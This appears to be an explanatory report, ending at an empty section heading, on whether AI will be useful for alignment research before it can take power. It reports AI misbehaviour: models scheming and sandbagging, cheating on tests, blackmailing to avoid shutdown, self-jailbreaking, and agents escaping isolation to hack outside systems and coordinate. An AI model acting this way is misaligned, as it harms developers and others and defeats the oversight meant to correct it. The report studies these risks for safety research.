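# Is there a period in which AI is highly capable but not yet powerful?

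## What is the window, and what bet rests on it?

Several well-known plans for making advanced artificial intelligence safe depend on a bet about timing. The idea is to build AI that can do research, withhold the means to take control of anything important, and study it closely under those conditions. Developers would then use it to help solve the unsolved problem of making AI safe before anyone builds something much stronger. The bet can succeed only if there is a window, a period in which AI is good enough at research to help but still too weak, or too confined, to overpower the people running it. Researchers disagree about whether there will be such a window, and those who expect one disagree about how long it would last.

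The bet depends on distinguishing capability from power, which talk of "powerful AI" usually conflates. Capability is what a system can do when given a task and the means to do it. Power is what a system can bring about in the world, through access that people grant it or that it takes. A model on an isolated computer that can find flaws in any bank's software, with one engineer reading its output, has a great deal of capability and little power. A mediocre trading program that can move a pension fund's money has less capability but more power. An AI system is unempowered if it lacks enough access, granted or obtainable, to cause irreversible harm, which is a matter of degree. Obtainable access counts because a system skilled enough to break out of its isolated computer has more power than its developers gave it, so past some point greater capability gives a system power without anyone's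 permission.

The unsolved problem is alignment, which means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Alignment research develops ways to make systems aligned and to find out whether they are, while capabilities research develops ways to make AI able to do more. The people who make the bet worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, because people could not supervise it as they supervise today's models. They see the problem as urgent because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors with less and less human involvement. An AI that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too, so the systems that make the window useful may also shorten it.

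### Two dates

This report uses its own notation to make the disagreements easier to locate. Let U be the date when AI first materially speeds up alignment research, and let D be the date when AI could take power irreversibly, given the access it has. The length of the window is D − U. If AI could take power before it was much use to alignment researchers, D − U would be negative and there would be no window.

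D depends on what the systems can access as well as on their skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that U falls at month 0. A developer that keeps its systems on isolated machines and lets them act only through a few monitored channels might not reach D until month 24. A developer that gives the same systems access to its internal network, the open internet and its customers' accounts might reach D at month 9. The window would be 24 months for the first developer and 9 for the second. If the second developer also took until month 10 to get any real alignment work out of its systems, its window would be minus one month.

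However, an AI needs computers, code and experimental results to do research, as a human researcher does, and a developer that withholds too much of this will delay U as well as D. The bet is therefore that people can give an AI enough access to do alignment research without giving it enough to take over.

Before D, people are safe from an AI takeover whatever the AI wants, but after D they are safe only if it wants the right things. Reaching D does not make a catastrophe certain, because an AI that could take power may never try.

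The closest published idea to this is the "sweet spot" that Joe Carlsmith, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, describes in *AI for AI safety*. In it, frontier AI systems are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to handle the alignment problem, if people can get that work out of them, but disempowering humanity is not an option for them, given the countermeasures people have taken. A footnote clarifies that the systems have no option for doing so that would succeed with non-trivial probability. On that reading, D arrives when a takeover attempt would have a real chance of success, well before it would be sure to work. The sweet spot is a range of capability rather than a period of time like the window, so even a wide one may be brief if progress is fast. Carlsmith does not claim that the sweet spot exists, and he thinks it is unclear whether anyone will benefit from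 one, "and especially not, for long".

Carlsmith also points out that AI may become useful for different kinds of safety work at different times. For example, it might help broker agreements between rival developers before it becomes useful for alignment research. U is defined here by alignment research alone, so AI may help with safety in other ways before U.

A critic in the discussion under the essay objected that Carlsmith treats capability as a single quantity and follows one developer, when different developers will reach dangerous systems at different times and everyone's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated schemes and had chosen simplicity. That seems fair for a sketch, but the objection applies just as much to the two dates, because a careful company can reach U on its own, while the D that matters to the world is the earliest one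 anywhere.

### What would have to be true

For the bet to pay off, four things have to hold.

1. The window opens, so that D comes after U.
2. People can draw useful work from the systems safely, at a time when nobody yet knows whether those systems are aligned.
3. There is enough time between U and D for that work to produce a solution.
4. Developers use the time, and spend computing power, staff and the AI's own labour on alignment when they could spend them on the next product.

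Any of these can fail while the others hold. A two-year window doesn't help if the systems produce research that looks sound but isn't, or if they are all being used to write commercial software. Carlsmith breaks this kind of strategy into five steps: reach or create the sweet spot, stay in it as long as possible, be able to get the useful work out, do "a ton" of it, and then "hopefully things are a lot better after that". The last step is uncertain because even a long, well-used window helps only as much as the research done in it turns out to be worth.

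Three of the four conditions depend mostly on facts about AI that nobody could have known in advance. The fourth, whether developers would use the time, depends on the companies, and one has already given a partial answer.

### From a blog post to a pledge

The bet took roughly its present form in March 2022, when Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, published "A minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A minimal viable product is the most basic version of a product that is still worth releasing. Leike's version was an AI system aligned just well enough, and capable enough, to speed up the work of aligning its successors. He thought this was an easier target than a complete solution, which humans might not be able to find unaided. The field also had more promising projects than researchers to pursue them, and an AI that did the research would let an organisation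 turn computing power, and so money, into progress on alignment. Leike acknowledged the main drawback, which was that a very similar system might speed up AI progress in general more than it sped up alignment.

One early commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A minimal viable product for alignment* said such systems accounted for a significant part of their optimism. They also saw "tons of ways that delegating alignment can fail" and considered getting good research out of early AI about as important as humans doing the research themselves, but not a substitute for it.

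In July 2023 the idea became company policy. OpenAI announced a team named Superalignment, under Leike and the company's cofounder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. OpenAI would run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence step by step. The company stated plainly that it had no way to steer a superintelligent AI, and that its existing techniques would stop working once humans could no longer supervise the systems. Its plan for aligning the automated researcher had three components:

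- a training method for tasks too hard for humans to judge alone, in which AI systems help with the judging;
- checks on the resulting model, by automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious internal workings;
- a test of the whole procedure, in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for this. "Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.

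Leike explained the thinking that month in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He said that the deadline was mid-2027 and that "human-level" was a loose description, since he expected systems far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He pictured automation advancing one type of task at a time, with human researchers concentrating on whatever was left. To get a really large gain, he said, one would want to automate 99 or 99.9% of the tasks. If all tasks take equally long and the AI does its share in no time, automating 90% of them makes the work at most 10 times faster, 99% at most 100 times, and 99.9% at most 1,000 times, because people still have to do the rest. U is therefore only where the gains begin. The enormous gains that people associate with automated research come when nearly all the tasks are automated, and AI may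 already have passed D by then.

He also proposed something close to tracking U and D by experiment. Researchers would measure how much a model helps with alignment research, separately measure how good it is at things that would make it dangerous, such as telling coherent lies or self-exfiltration, and compare the two. In self-exfiltration, a model copies itself to outside computers by breaking through security or by persuading an engineer to do it. Filan raised the worry that a system creative enough to have new ideas about alignment, able to plan, and expert in how AI goes wrong already sounds dangerous, and he asked what would be left for it to solve if people could align it.

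Leike, the head of the project, responded to the worry about danger by saying that the question is empirical: "It's really difficult to know in which order which skills get unlocked." In terms of the two dates, he did not know whether D − U was positive, and thought nobody could yet know. He expected the first automated researcher to work out how to align a somewhat better version of itself, which would do the same for its successor, rather than tackle superintelligence directly. He considered a fast takeoff (a quick passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) "reasonably likely", and saw automated researchers as the way to keep up with one, since they might do thousands of years' worth of work in a week.

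### What became of the team and the pledge

The team lasted less than a year, though it published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike resigned two days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned them. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the work into its broader research. By August others had left, including the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu and the cofounder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024).

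The team never received the promised computing power, according to Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that its allocation never came close to 20%, and that the leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. They differed on when the problem began. Five said it grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and one said it had been there from the start. Leike, however, made the central complaint publicly under his own name: "Sometimes we were struggling for compute".

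It was never clear what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years with the bulk at the end. The phrase "secured to date" also based the amount on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would become a smaller share of its total compute each time it bought more chips. And OpenAI had committed the 20% to superintelligence alignment, a problem it expected many teams to work on, so a defender of the company could say that one team's budget does not settle whether it kept the pledge.

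In a 2024 letter, members of the US Senate asked OpenAI to state by 13 August whether it would honour the commitment. On 1 August Altman posted that at least 20% of computing resources would go to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. He presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, but the 2023 announcement had described the superintelligence work as additional to existing safety work on products such as ChatGPT, and Altman's wording appears to count both. After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote of rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". By Kahn's account, they now put far more weight on testing models under development than on working out how to make future, more powerful ones safe.

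This is limited evidence against the bet, because it comes from one company at a time when the window was not open. In 2024, no AI could have turned the missing computing power into large amounts of alignment research. Executives might give alignment more chips once each extra chip produced visible progress, but they might just as easily give it fewer, since the same chips would also speed up capabilities research. The episode does show that the team had little basis for holding its company to a public promise without an agreed way of measuring it.

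### Who holds the bet in 2026

Work on the idea continued after the team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team, and *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, reports that he is still hopeful. He does not think the field is ready to align AI smarter than people, but he thinks it is "much easier" to build a model that matches human alignment researchers and "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well". This is the minimal viable product of 2022 with a stricter requirement for trust. Carlsmith finds a similar aim in Sam Bowman's account of Anthropic's strategy. Bowman, who is also a researcher there, called that part of the strategy "making the AI do our homework".

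Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all claim that their models already contribute to their own development, and according to Transformer, AI companies have "effectively admitted" that they will have to hand safety work to AI once it improves itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, said the companies are motivated by a fear that humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust". This is a weaker endorsement of the bet than Leike's, since the companies could think it necessary without thinking it good. Some people reject the bet outright. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, held that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability and should first find ways to make people more intelligent.

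Leike qualified his optimism in January 2026, writing that "we're still doing alignment 'on easy mode' since our models aren't really superhuman yet".

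## Why expect such a window to open?

The most developed argument for a window compares building an automated alignment researcher with building an aligned superintelligence. Carlsmith made this argument in April 2025, in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He wrote that he used to judge how hard alignment was by asking how humans could align a superintelligence unaided. He now considers that the wrong question, because humans could start with the automated researcher that Leike proposed.

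### An easier target than superintelligence

An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, so it would count as an automated alignment researcher. Some weaker systems would plausibly count too, and Carlsmith assumes that they are no harder to align. Building an automated alignment researcher is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If humans could align a superintelligence alone, they could also build the researcher first and then align the superintelligence with its help. Humans might also be able to build a researcher that can align a superintelligence even if they could never align one themselves.

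This argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't yet show that there will be a window. Suppose that only a superintelligence could do expert-level alignment research. The argument would still be valid, because a superintelligence counts as an automated alignment researcher, but the first useful system would arrive well after D. The window therefore depends on the further claim that an automated alignment researcher is "actively much easier" to build than a superintelligence, because a far weaker system would be enough. Carlsmith grants that someone might think safely automating expert-level research is nearly as hard as aligning a superintelligence. He doubts that it is, because he expects superintelligent abilities to create additional problems. He also suspects that much of the resistance to the plan comes from people who think humans must make more progress on alignment themselves before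 they can safely use any AI to help.

He expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. He adds that rogue AIs would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for themselves, presumably because they too would want successors that share their aims. So someone would probably have AI capable of this research "for at least some period prior to a loss of control".

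The point about rogue AIs is weak support, because "eventually" could mean after they had taken over, when they would have all the time and computing power they wanted. An AI might be able to take power through hacking and persuasion while still being poor at choosing research questions. The premise would then be false, because the first system able to take over would be no use as an alignment researcher.

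Even if the premise is true, the period it guarantees may not be the window. Carlsmith's period ends when humans lose control, but the window ends at D, when AI first becomes able to take control from them. His entire period might therefore fall after D.

But U requires less than he does. AI can speed up alignment research materially long before it matches the top experts at every task, and there is some evidence that it has. According to Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), people wrote most of the research code by hand at the start of 2025, and by the end of the year Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing almost all of it. Claude had also taken over most of the reading of transcripts and could run standard experiments mostly by itself. In an informal poll late that year, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This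 is a rough measure from employees of the company that sells the tools, and it suggests a modest gain. Few researchers thought the models of 2025 could take over, so if a gain of that size counts as material, a window had already opened by the end of that year. It is still an open question whether the window extends to the much larger gains that the bet requires.

### Having the capability and getting the work

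Carlsmith's claim about timing concerns what AI systems could do, and people might still fail to get them to do it. He counts a system as capable if it would do the task well given a different prompt or a little more training. A developer could therefore own a capable alignment researcher and get nothing useful from it. He gives several ways this could happen:

- The system might be scheming, which means hiding its aims from its developers in order to pursue them later. It could sabotage the research, or withhold its best work, which researchers call sandbagging.
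- A system with no hidden aims might still flatter the biases of the people judging it, cheat on the tests they set, or produce work that nobody knows how to assess.
- Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Developers might also never do the tedious engineering that fits a system to a particular job.

Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that experiments or formal proofs can check. He thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, and if the first capable AI researchers come soon, developers will probably train them in similar ways. Some people he has met think that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. If they are right, any system good enough to help would also try to undermine its own help. Carlsmith thinks people might still get some research out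 of such systems if they could check it thoroughly and block every other route to harm. He finds the idea frightening and would accept it only as a temporary measure.

Even if the capability arrives before D, U can't come until people can get trustworthy work out of the systems, and D may come first.

### Progress in small steps

People who expect AI to improve gradually are also optimistic because they expect to survive their mistakes and learn from them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research and the safety organisation FAR.AI, takes this view furthest. He quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in March 2026. He argues that alignment is easier than people expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He does not think any new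 model will gain a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to overpower everyone else. His reasons are that new models need enormous amounts of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth.

Garriga-Alonso's essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* describes how this could continue, with developers using each aligned model to help supervise and align the next. He thinks the biggest objection is that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide any scheming in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and that nobody has seen them scheming to take over there. He sees no reason why they would suddenly start. He describes himself as fairly, though not fully, convinced. His argument is fair for present models but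 less reassuring about any future model that can reason without writing its thoughts down.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, changed his mind more sharply. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Like Garriga-Alonso, he thinks that weaker but aligned models can help people oversee stronger ones, and he found current models more aligned than he had expected. Smooth progress matters to this view too, because a weaker model can judge a stronger one only if the gap between them is small enough.

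Leike is optimistic because he has seen corrections work. In *Alignment is not solved* he recalls that the first models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful results) lied, cheated on programming tests and would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. In 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. Anthropic measures the problem with automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. On this measure, which he calls the best available and very imperfect, the company's models improved markedly between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one kind of misbehaviour, harmful actions such as blackmail during a task, to "essentially 0". He expects the automated alignment researcher to emerge through "a bunch of incremental improvements" to existing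 models, which would let developers improve their safeguards at the same pace. But he warns that automated research may speed up progress so much that little time is left to align superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, doubts that there will be enough time to learn by trial and error.

It is unclear whether the three men still hold these views after the events of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of the systems isolating them during tests of their hacking ability. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased model and describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Anthropic reported that its own models had gained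 unauthorised access to outside systems during similar tests.

People survived and studied these failures, as Garriga-Alonso would predict. But Anthropic, where Leike works, has given reasons to doubt how well the correcting works. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in the safety reports on earlier models but had not fixed them. A near-zero score for blackmail had not ruled out other harmful behaviour.

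People can learn from AI failures only if they find them before much stronger systems arrive, and finding them can also take a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, one of which happened in January 2026, the month Leike published his optimistic post. Anthropic didn't find it until August, when it already had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a group of tests with internet access, which staff discovered while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and had removed the usual safeguards against hacking, so the model might have behaved better in ordinary use.

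Small steps also don't prevent every kind of decisive advantage. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds, only one of which involves a single AI agent that could take over alone. A large group of agents that couldn't take over individually might be able to do so together, even if each was only slightly better than its predecessor. A misaligned model that helped train its successor could also pass on its aims without any sudden jump in ability for people to notice.

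The continuity argument therefore depends less on smooth progress than on people detecting and fixing each serious failure while they still can. An irreversible failure would refute the argument, but too late for anyone to act on it. An earlier warning would be a widening gap between how fast developers release new models and how fast they find and fix the problems in old ones. Garriga-Alonso seems to accept that trial and error has limits. In an undated profile for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Garriga-Alonso calls aligning current models "basically solved", but writes that for future models people must forecast problems and solve them before they come up.

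### Many copies of a merely expert system

A developer that has trained one expert-level system can run many copies of it, each working faster than a person. Carlsmith points out that human researchers are slow and scarce. A thousand fast copies could do a great deal of research even if none were superhuman, though how many years of human work they could do depends on the available chips and the length of the window. Running many copies could also make U come earlier. If enough copies can make up for lower quality, a developer can get a material gain from weaker systems, which are presumably further from being able to take over.

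In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suggests that AI may remain poor at research taste, the judgement of which questions are worth pursuing. Developers could then let the models try many things that a researcher with better taste would skip, keep the promising findings, and have the models repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Carlsmith adds that experiments on AI models run at computer speed, unlike experiments in biology, and often need less computing power than capabilities research. He makes an exception for experiments that require training large models from scratch, which could quickly become expensive.

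All this assumes that research progress accumulates even when the researchers are copies of one another. A commenter on Leike's post objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or of a few closely related ones, tend to make the same mistakes. As an invented example, suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a certain flaw. Five reviewers whose errors are independent will all miss it about 0.2% of the time, but five copies with the same blind spot will all miss it 30% of the time. The commenter added that judgement enters every part of the work, from how to structure code to which results to plot, so people can't just pick out the doubtful decisions and check those. Researchers could test how serious this problem is by planting known errors in a body of work and comparing how many are caught by ten copies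 and by a hundred.

Carlsmith accepts that if no amount of research at the level of top human experts would solve alignment, large numbers of automated experts would not solve it either, unless they could first build something better than themselves.

Copies of an AI can also combine their power. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried about* (2026) reports that investigations into OpenAI's incidents found that, over several months, more than 1,000 of its agents exploited at least one previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolation. The agents then communicated, took on different roles and passed information to later generations of agents. Some gave up their own computing resources to gather information for others. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one "feels like it's more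 than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is one person's impression rather than a measurement, but she had seen the evidence closely.

Running more copies may therefore bring D forward as well as U. The argument from numbers supports a window only if large groups of AI agents become useful at research before they become able to take over together, and the July incident is some evidence that groups can become dangerous early. A developer could try to keep the copies from communicating, as OpenAI did, but copies that cannot share their results are also less useful for research.

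## Why might the window never open?

Some researchers think the bet fails at its first condition, because AI will not be much use to alignment researchers until it is capable of taking over. They give four main reasons. AI strong enough to make a difference may also be strong enough to defeat its makers. AI may jump from weak to superintelligent with almost nothing in between. Building an automated alignment researcher may require the alignment solution it was meant to find. And progress will not stop at the human level. The models of 2026 provide evidence about whether useful AI must be dangerous, but very little evidence about whether a new kind of algorithm will overtake them.

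### Must useful AI be dangerous?

Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the best-known version of this argument in 2022, in a long list of reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised edition of the list, argues that a developer gains nothing lasting by building only a weak and harmless system, because someone else will build a stronger one. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He concludes that while the leader has few rivals, it must use its AI for something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. He calls this a "pivotal use". His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He doesn't recommend it, and offers it as a mild overestimate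 of how much power the task would take.

Yudkowsky then argues that no AI could do such a thing while being too weak to threaten anyone. People need AI for the task because they cannot work out how to do it themselves. An AI that can work it out will make plans that people cannot fully check, and will have the abilities needed to defeat them. He remarks that a sponge is very safe too, but building one does not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

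In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, apply this reasoning to the plan of having AI solve alignment. They argue that a human-level AI would fail, as human researchers have, and would say so if it were honest. In their view, an AI that could succeed would have to outdo humanity's geniuses, and people shouldn't build such an AI, and couldn't trust it, until they had solved alignment.

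This places the date when AI could *solve* alignment after D. But the window depends on U, the earlier date when AI first speeds up alignment research. To show that the window never opens, one would also have to show that AI too weak to solve alignment is too weak to help much with it.

Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, tries to close this gap. He starts from Greenblatt's thought experiment about AIs that outperform the top human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy. Rogero thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that such abilities, combined with the speed and ubiquity of today's models, would be enough to take over the world. He is more than 90% confident that any AI smart enough to solve alignment would be smart enough to wonder why it should do so. The work would raise that question because the AI would spend the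 equivalent of years thinking about the motives of AI systems and what follows from them.

Rogero quotes a colleague's list of likely outcomes for weaker systems: the AI might be as stumped as everyone else, see that helping is against its interests, be confidently wrong, or visibly get nowhere. Rogero gives AI companies a 2% chance of finding and holding a level of ability at which an AI can solve alignment but will not notice and act on its own misalignment. One reader who answered the same question put the chance at 11%. Both answers depend on the premise that the AI starts out misaligned, which Greenblatt disputes, so neither is an estimate of whether the window will open.

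Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts much of the pessimism, including a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. But he thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how useful AI will be before it is catastrophically dangerous. He expects AI to contribute in small ways at first, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can do that, he expects it to be able to speed up alignment research greatly too. He thinks AI will gradually get better at improving itself, with no special threshold at which it becomes smart enough to do so.

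Christiano also rejects the search for a single decisive act, because he thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is a threat, and take up opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow. He grants that none of this eliminates the problem, because it isn't obvious that AI will solve alignment if humans can't.

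Greenblatt made a similar reply in the discussion under Rogero's essay. He agrees that AIs able to take over all safety research could also take over the world if they were misaligned and people deferred to them, "almost by definition". He wants people to use a large amount of extra labour from less capable AI to make those later systems trustworthy. His plan therefore requires U to come before D, but it doesn't require AI to solve alignment before D. Buck Shlegeris, his colleague at Redwood Research, added that he does not imagine keeping a misaligned AI ignorant of its own misalignment, but thinks people can get useful work out of it anyway.

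Whether extra labour would be enough depends on what the unsolved part of alignment is like. Simon Lermen, another participant in that discussion, compared it to an excavation. Every extra shovel helps if the site is all sand, but if there is bedrock underneath, digging stops there until someone has a genius-level breakthrough. He thinks bedrock is more likely. In that case AI could do plenty of work on topics such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, without making progress on the deepest problems. The window would still open, but it would be much less useful.

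Greenblatt's extra labour would come from running many copies, which may also bring D forward. A commenter on *Could we automate AI alignment research?* accepts that people could safely run one roughly human-level AI researcher without understanding how it works, but doubts they could keep large numbers of much faster ones working toward their chosen goal.

The models of 2026 count against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which AI is no help until it is dangerous. By the end of 2025, Claude was already writing almost all of the research code for Leike's colleagues. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer describes a small test in which he asked an AI, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could in its environment. It did so without help after the first prompt. When he asked for improvements,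 it tried and evaluated many, apparently with some success. The resulting model was not very good, which didn't surprise him because the AI probably had little computing power.

This is the ordinary labour that Christiano predicted. It doesn't affect the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about what a full solution would take, because no AI has come close to producing one. It also doesn't show that useful AI is safe. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because driving either takes the same skill. The break-ins of July 2026 illustrate his point, since an AI that can find and fix flaws in its developer's software can also find them in other people's.

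### A jump from weak to superintelligent

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the human brain learns, expects little or no window for a different reason. In "Foom and Doom" (2025), he predicts that a new, more brain-like kind of algorithm will go from weak to superintelligent with little in between. "Foom" is slang for an extremely fast takeoff. Byrnes does not expect today's language models to become superintelligent.

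Such an algorithm might learn by building a model of the world and planning with it. A research group could work on it for years, getting worse results than language models and little outside attention. Once the group had fixed the last flaws, the system might be able to learn almost anything, much as the same brain design lets people learn both farming and physics. The algorithm might be impressive but still weak for a couple of years, or it might skip that stage entirely. A shortage of chips might not slow it down if the human brain needs as little computation as some people estimate.

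The main evidence against a jump is that language models have improved in steps since 2023, and people have found uses for them at each step. Even the shift to Claude writing Anthropic's research code took most of a year, which left people time to notice and use it. Christiano had expected gradual progress because training favours AI that does impressive things, so before anyone has a system that can design molecular machines, someone will have one that can do something slightly less impressive. A secret leap by a small group would also be hard if, as seems likely, testing a new learning algorithm takes a lot of computing power.

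Even language models might have improved in a sudden jump. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggested that gradual improvement could end once developers learned to generate much better training data, through reinforcement learning and by having AI practise against itself. Superintelligence might then follow quickly, and the commenter worried that it would be hard to stop at a system that could do research on its own but was not yet much better than people. Developers have since trained models heavily with reinforcement learning, and there has been no jump to superintelligence so far.

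Byrnes can accept all of this, because smooth progress in language models is weak evidence about an algorithm that works differently. But if language models already speed up alignment research, U has passed and the window is open, so his argument would be about when it closes (D) rather than whether it opens. His algorithm could close it with hardly any warning. Much of the alignment research done by then would be about language models and might not apply to whatever replaced them.

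Christiano may have become less confident of a gradual takeoff. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported a recent conversation in which Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff at 40%. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A takeoff too fast to meet this definition could still leave a window. The same commenter thought Christiano's predictions had been more accurate than Yudkowsky's, though not by a huge margin.

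### Does the plan assume its own solution?

Conitzer argues that "fully automating AI alignment research seems a contradiction in terms". If people build an automated alignment researcher, let it align its own successors, and take no further part, then building it is the last alignment work they do. The system, including its method for aligning later systems, either is aligned with humanity or isn't, and nothing people do afterwards will change that. So they still have to solve the alignment problem, and they have to do it before they hand over the research.

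He allows one possible exception. If the AI could faithfully simulate human beings, it could consult the simulations, and people would in a sense still be contributing. Nobody can simulate people that faithfully today. A less faithful simulation would rely on the AI's own learned model of people, and developers would already have needed to get that model right when they aligned the AI.

Conitzer doubts that people could do this last task well, because they do not know what they are preparing for. At a FAR.AI event in October 2026, he joined a working group on the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. The conditions that members listed in a spreadsheet ranged from reducing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members differed so widely because they were imagining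 different futures. In one, a much stronger version of today's AI still acts mainly through computers. In another, AI runs factories and robots by itself, for reasons that people can follow. In the most extreme, AI understands the world in ways that people cannot grasp, and asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog which country to move to. He is not sure that anyone has thought much about which of these to expect.

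Rogero put the circularity more bluntly in his exchange with Greenblatt, writing that anyone who knew how to build a powerful AI without misaligned goals would not need that AI to solve alignment.

This would be decisive if aligning any powerful AI were equally hard. Greenblatt thinks it might be much easier to align a system that is only just capable enough to take over the research than one that is wildly superhuman, and Carlsmith prefers the easier target for the same reason. Greenblatt and Rogero turned out to mean different things by "aligned". Rogero meant an AI that steers entirely towards human values and would still do so after reflecting on them, while Greenblatt meant one that reliably pursues the aims people intend when they defer to it on safety research. If Greenblatt's standard is enough, people can solve the smaller problem themselves and get AI's help with the larger one.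 He thinks even the smaller problem is probably hard, but also that AI is reasonably likely not to scheme by default.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, relies, like Leike, on each AI aligning a slightly better successor. But small risks add up over many generations. If, to use invented numbers, each step had an independent 98% chance of preserving alignment and nobody repaired failures, alignment would survive ten steps about 82% of the time and 35 steps about 49% of the time. People would also have to align the first AI themselves.

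People could escape the circle more directly by continuing to take part in alignment research. Conitzer thinks some help from highly capable AI is a good idea, and his argument applies only once people have stopped taking part. As long as they review the results, decide what to try next and correct what goes wrong, their alignment work doesn't end with building the AI researcher. They might not even need to align it fully, if Carlsmith is right that a scheming AI could still produce some usable research.

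Conitzer is not confident that human review would stay meaningful. If experienced judges already tend to defer to a fairly simple program that labels a defendant "high-risk", people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable successor. Even if the AI tried to keep people involved, the process could move too fast for them or require judgements too complex for them to make. These are reasons to think that review would fail late in the process, but they don't show that AI can't speed up alignment research earlier. The circularity argument is therefore about what people must finish before they hand over to AI.

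That argument can't be tested on the models of 2026, because no developer is known to have made a full handover. But experience with these models does support Conitzer's case for keeping people involved. He points to several safety failures of the past two years that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. One is the precise form of the recent hacking incidents. Another is self-jailbreaking, in which a model's step-by-step reasoning leads it to override its safety training. If people had made a full handover two years ago, their automated researcher would have had to notice and handle these failures alone.

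### No stop at the human level

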